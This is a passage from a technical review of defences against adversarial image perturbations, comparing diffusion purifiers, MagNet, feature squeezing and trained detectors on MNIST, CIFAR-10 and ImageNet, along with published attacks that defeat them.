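| JPEG compression | 89.4% | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 95.2% | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff (2024) | 95.4% | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| Attention-based noise | 95.6% | 6.0% | 69.6% |
| SSNI (2025) | 97.8% | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The attention-based method of Pei and colleagues did slightly worse than DiffPure against the stronger attack, despite adding more noise to the regions the classifier attends to. SSNI, which chooses the amount of noise for each image, preserved the most correct labels but was the easiest diffusion purifier in the table to defeat. Both SSNI results would be expected if it added less noise on average, though they don't establish that it did.

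Perturbations made through a mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, whereas those made through the simple diffusion purifier fooled the mean filter 94.2% of the time. Perturbations that survive diffusion purification therefore usually survive averaging too. This is probably because they vary more smoothly across the image, but the study did not measure their spatial frequencies.

All the attacks in the table optimised a separate perturbation for each image. Wang and colleagues also ran a generator-based attack, FAP, but only against classifiers without a purifier. How well generator-made perturbations work after diffusion purification probably depends on whether their effect comes from fine checkerboards or broad shapes.

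## Detecting adversarial inputs

A detector only has to recognise that an attacker has changed an image, not recover the original. It computes a score for each input and rejects any that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate (the share of attacks caught) but also the false-positive rate (the share of genuine images rejected).

False positives matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is adversarial, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 5%. In a million images, it correctly flags 950 and wrongly flags 49,950, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images are adversarial. This problem is easy to miss in tests with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images.

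Detectors usually score an input using a network trained on attack examples, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, or the change in the classifier's output when the input is filtered.

### Networks trained on examples of attacks

A network with two outputs can learn to separate genuine images from adversarial ones. Its score is the probability it assigns to the adversarial class. The usual threshold is 0.5, and raising it reduces false positives but causes the network to miss more attacks.

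Ozbulak and colleagues trained such detectors on ImageNet. For each of the four losses in their comparison, they made 50,000 adversarial images against a ResNet-50. They gave five pretrained networks a new final layer and trained each one on 47,500 genuine images and their adversarial versions. The remaining 2,500 pairs were the test set. The table gives the share of all test images that each detector labelled correctly:

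| Source of the perturbation | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 59% | 79% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Sign of cross-entropy | 92% | 96% | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Target logit | 94% | 95% | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Target and rival logits | 74% | 90% | 95% | 96% | 97% |

AlexNet scored 59% on cross-entropy perturbations because it accepted 88% of genuine images but caught only 30% of adversarial ones. ResNet-152 caught 94% of the same attacks with a false-positive rate of 4%. On signed perturbations, it caught 99% with a false-positive rate of 1%.

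The paper does not test why signed perturbations are easy to detect, but smooth areas are a likely reason. Taking the sign changes pixels in a clear sky as much as pixels on the object. Neighbouring sky pixels normally differ by about one intensity level. If the attack raises one by two levels and lowers the next by two, they end up three to five levels apart. A convolutional network can easily measure such differences, and they occur all over the image. The plain cross-entropy gradient hardly changes pixels that have little influence on the label, so it should leave fewer of these traces.

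This cannot be the whole explanation, because perturbations from the target's logit were about as easy to detect without a sign operation. The size of the perturbation may also matter. Unlike the cross-entropy gradient, the logit gradient does not shrink near the end of an attack, so following it can keep enlarging the perturbation. Ozbulak and colleagues do not report the perturbation sizes in this experiment.

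They also trained detectors on all four kinds of perturbation together, using 200,000 adversarial and 200,000 genuine images. ResNet-152 detected 97% of the attacks with a 1% false-positive rate, while AlexNet detected 64% with a 19% false-positive rate. However, 150,000 of the genuine images came from a larger collection, ImageNet-10K, which supplied none of the adversarial ones. A detector that only recognised an image's collection would classify 87.5% of the images correctly, but would misclassify a quarter of the genuine ones as adversarial. ResNet-152 must have learned more than that, but the single-attack results are cleaner evidence.

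Both sets of figures may be slightly optimistic because Ozbulak and colleagues chose the best training run by its accuracy on the test images. They also found that detectors trained on fewer images gave inconsistent results.

### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) built MagNet, a defence that needs no adversarial images for training. It combines detectors with an autoencoder filter, which they call a reformer.

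One kind of detector uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained on clean images should reproduce similar images well and unfamiliar ones less well. For an input x and its reconstruction AE(x), the score is

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖ₚ,

where p is 1 for the sum of absolute errors or 2 for their Euclidean length.

The choice of norm affects which perturbations are easiest to detect. Suppose an autoencoder normally makes an error of 0.01 on each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, which gives an L1 score of 7.84 and an L2 score of 0.28. If an attack raises the error at one pixel to 1, the L1 score increases by only 13%, while the L2 score almost quadruples. Meng and Chen used two detectors on MNIST, one with each norm.

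The threshold comes from genuine validation images. On MNIST, Meng and Chen allowed each detector a false-positive rate of 0.1% on 5,000 images, so at most five digits could exceed it. A threshold that depends on so few images is rather imprecise. (They write that they chose the highest threshold meeting this condition, but they presumably meant the lowest, because raising a threshold never adds false positives.)

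Small perturbations may hardly affect the reconstruction error, so Meng and Chen added another kind of detector for CIFAR-10. It compares the classifier's probabilities for the input, P, with those for its reconstruction, Q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q),

where KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ·log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). The score is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are equal and about 0.69 when they have no overlap.

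This score misses changes that leave the classifier very confident in the same label. With two labels, reducing the margin between the logits from 20 to 10 barely changes the top label's probability, which stays almost exactly 1. MagNet therefore divides the logits by a number called the temperature before computing the probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the margins become 2 and 1, which give the top label probabilities of 0.88 and 0.73. The CIFAR-10 version used two of these detectors, with temperatures of 10 and 40.

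MagNet rejects an input if any detector's score exceeds its threshold. Otherwise, the reformer reconstructs the image and the classifier labels the result. The table shows the share of adversarial images that MagNet either rejected or labeled correctly. The attacker did not know about MagNet.

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, MagNet | CIFAR-10, no defence | CIFAR-10, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
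| FGSM | 91.1% | 100% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Iterative, L∞ | 72.0% | 100% | 11.1% | 99.9% |
| Iterative, L2 | 76.6% | 100% | 6.6% | 83.3% |
| DeepFool | 19.1% | 99.4% | 4.5% | 93.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0% | 99.5% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0% | 92.0% | 0% | 77.5% |

The FGSM result on MNIST means little because the step size was only 0.01 and the unprotected classifier was still right 91% of the time. On CIFAR-10, MagNet reduced accuracy on clean images from 90.6% to 86.8%, so its perfect score against FGSM must come mostly from rejecting images rather than repairing them.

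Meng and Chen also varied κ, the margin that the Carlini-Wagner attack aims for. On CIFAR-10, the reformer repaired most examples with a small margin, and the detectors caught most of those with a large one. MagNet was weakest at intermediate margins, where the reformer had begun to fail but the perturbations were not yet easy to detect. It still handled more than 80% of those examples correctly.

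When the attacker knew the autoencoder, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0% in a test without the detectors. Meng and Chen then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random for each test, which raised accuracy to about 81%. Accuracy was zero the one time in eight that the attack targeted the right autoencoder, and around 93% otherwise. Meng and Chen did not test an attack designed to fool all eight.

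Later that year, *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) reported attacks that defeated MagNet more than 99% of the time with only slightly larger perturbations, even though the attacker did not have the defender's autoencoders. Its attacks also defeated the APE-GAN filter every time.

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found that attacks that limit the L1 size of the perturbation easily got past MagNet on both datasets, even when the attacker knew nothing about it. MagNet's good results therefore depended partly on which norms Meng and Chen chose for their tests.

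### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) compares a model's outputs before and after filtering, using three simple filters instead of an autoencoder: rounding pixel values to fewer levels, replacing each pixel with the median of a small window, and averaging similar patches of the image.

The score is the sum of the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities before and after filtering. It ranges from 0 to 2. If the probabilities change from (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) to (0.85, 0.10, 0.05), the score is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. With several filters, the detector uses the highest score.

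Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of the genuine images used for calibration exceeded it. The resulting threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST but 1.14 on CIFAR-10. A score of 1.14 means that 57% of the probability has moved to other labels, so the filters must have greatly changed the classifier's output even on some genuine CIFAR-10 images.

The table gives detection rates for successful attacks made without knowledge of the detector. For the Carlini-Wagner attacks, it shows the lower of two rates, one for each choice of target label.

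| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | – | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 100% | 100% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 100% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 91.1% | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| All attacks tested | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False-positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |

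Each rate comes from only about 50 images, but the gaps on the colour datasets are too large to be due to chance. Feature squeezing had the most trouble detecting FGSM and its iterative version, whose signed steps trained networks detected easily. Xu and colleagues suspect that these attacks make perturbations too large for the filters to remove. If the wrong label survives filtering, the outputs before and after match, so the score stays low. By contrast, a larger perturbation should be easier for a trained network or a reconstruction-error detector to spot.

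The results also show the cost of reducing false positives. To compare their method with MagNet, Xu and colleagues raised their thresholds to match MagNet's false-positive rates:

| Dataset | False-positive rate | Feature squeezing | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.8% | 95.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.9% | 50.5% |

Feature squeezing's detection rate fell by about 20 percentage points on both datasets. MagNet's rates are lower here than in its own paper, partly because this comparison counts rejected images but not repaired ones.

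Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, though only on MNIST. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 24% to 44% when it had to produce a particular label. Many of the altered digits looked suspicious, and limiting each pixel change to 0.3 reduced success to 1% or less. They applied this limit by clipping finished perturbations, so an attack that searched within the limit from the start might have done better.

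Randomizing the rounding filter reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17%, but an attack that accounted for the randomness raised it to 46.5%. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that existing attacks at stronger settings could easily evade the combined detector with little visible distortion.

### Ten detectors re-examined

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated all ten with attacks designed for each method. Even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use, six of the methods were considerably less effective than their inventors believed.

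Several detectors seemed effective because their inventors tested them on weak attacks. One, which used the classifier's internal layers, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA examples on CIFAR-10, but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner examples, with a false-positive rate of 28%. Another caught 80% of L-BFGS examples on ImageNet with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner found that it caught 62% of Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST, with a false-positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a false-positive rate of 40%. The change of dataset may explain part of that drop.

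The next table shows how much larger the perturbations had to be on MNIST when the attacker knew the detector:

| Detector | Average L2 size |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained on attacks | 2.31 |
| Variation between predictions when random units are switched off | 3.68 |
| Similarity of internal features to those of training images | 3.81 |

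People begin to notice perturbations at a size of about 3.8. On CIFAR-10, the detector based on random predictions was the most effective. It forced perturbations to be about five times larger, but they remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction and described this detector as the only one they had not completely broken.

Carlini and Wagner's main criticism of small datasets concerns MNIST. One detector worked on MNIST digits by looking for changes along directions in which the training images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this success to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in genuine digits but often slightly brighter in adversarial ones. They found no such difference on CIFAR-10. The feature-similarity detector also failed on CIFAR-10, because 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical of their assigned label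 than the originals did.

Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to test detectors on datasets beyond MNIST, use strong attacks, show that attackers who know about the detector still fail, and report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Ozbulak and colleagues replied in 2020 that CIFAR-10 is also too small. They argue that perturbation patterns are more distinctive on ImageNet, which would explain why their detectors worked when similar ones had failed. A plausible statistical reason is that a 224 × 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so a detector can combine many more weak clues.

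The two studies differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, the trained detectors that Carlini and Wagner examined caught 70% of attacks only at a false-positive rate of 40%. Those attacks searched for the smallest perturbation, whereas Ozbulak and colleagues used simple gradient steps and, for the two-logit loss, a margin of 20, so their perturbations were probably larger and easier to detect. Ozbulak and colleagues also had five times as many original images for each attack as CIFAR-10 has test images, and did not train a detector on CIFAR-10 for comparison.

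More importantly, in their reply Ozbulak and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, although such attacks had defeated every detector in the 2017 study. Their results show that networks can recognise the usual patterns of several attacks on ImageNet, but not whether attackers could avoid producing those patterns.

### Unseen attacks and trained generators

The performance of detectors trained on adversarial examples can depend heavily on the attacks used in training. Meng and Chen describe an earlier detector that missed small perturbations when trained on large ones, and rejected many genuine images when trained on small ones. Carlini and Wagner found some generalisation, as detectors trained on untargeted attacks also caught targeted ones. Ozbulak and colleagues used the same four losses for training and testing, so their accuracies do not measure detection of unseen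 attacks.

Among recent detectors, those in *USAD* (2026) did well against sparse attacks, but that result does not extend to dense perturbations or trained generators.

None of the studies in this section that report results by attack tested generator-made perturbations, so their detectability can only be inferred. Baluja and Fischer's perturbation ATNs produced a pattern that recurs in the same corner of every photograph, which a trained network should easily learn. But their MNIST generators left the background empty, so a detector that relies on bright border pixels would probably miss their outputs.

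Reconstruction error may also work poorly against generators that rebuild the whole image. Their output has already lost much of the detail that autoencoders have trouble reproducing, so a detector's autoencoder could reconstruct it unusually well. AdvGAN also trains its generator to fool a discriminator, which is itself a detector. This training may help its attacks evade other trained detectors, but how much it helps would have to be tested directly.

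### Does pruning make detection harder?

No one appears to have tested a detector on the same perturbations before and after pruning. Niu and colleagues removed random parts of ImageNet perturbations but measured only the classifier's accuracy. Their results suggest that, at larger step sizes, an attacker could halve the number of pixels that FGSM changes and still fool the classifier almost as often. Whether this helps the attacker avoid detection probably depends on which score the detector uses.

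Pruning should lower reconstruction error, especially under the L1 norm. If all changes are the same size, the perturbation's L1 norm falls in proportion to the number of changes removed, while its L2 norm falls more slowly. Pruning would also remove many of the small changes in smooth areas that a trained network might use to detect an attack. A network trained only on dense perturbations could therefore miss pruned ones, although training on pruned examples might restore its accuracy.

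Detectors that compare a model's outputs before and after filtering may benefit from pruning. Pruning leaves less margin, so a filter is more likely to change the label back, which raises the detection score. This works only if the filter removes isolated changes. On CIFAR-10, median filtering alone caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner L0 attacks, while rounding pixel values to 32 levels caught less than 10%.

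Results are also mixed for attacks that change few pixels from the start. The L0 attack was the most successful Carlini-Wagner attack against MagNet on both datasets, but feature squeezing caught nearly all L0 examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. These attacks can enlarge the changes they keep, but pruning cannot, so pruned perturbations may be easier or harder to detect than either result suggests.
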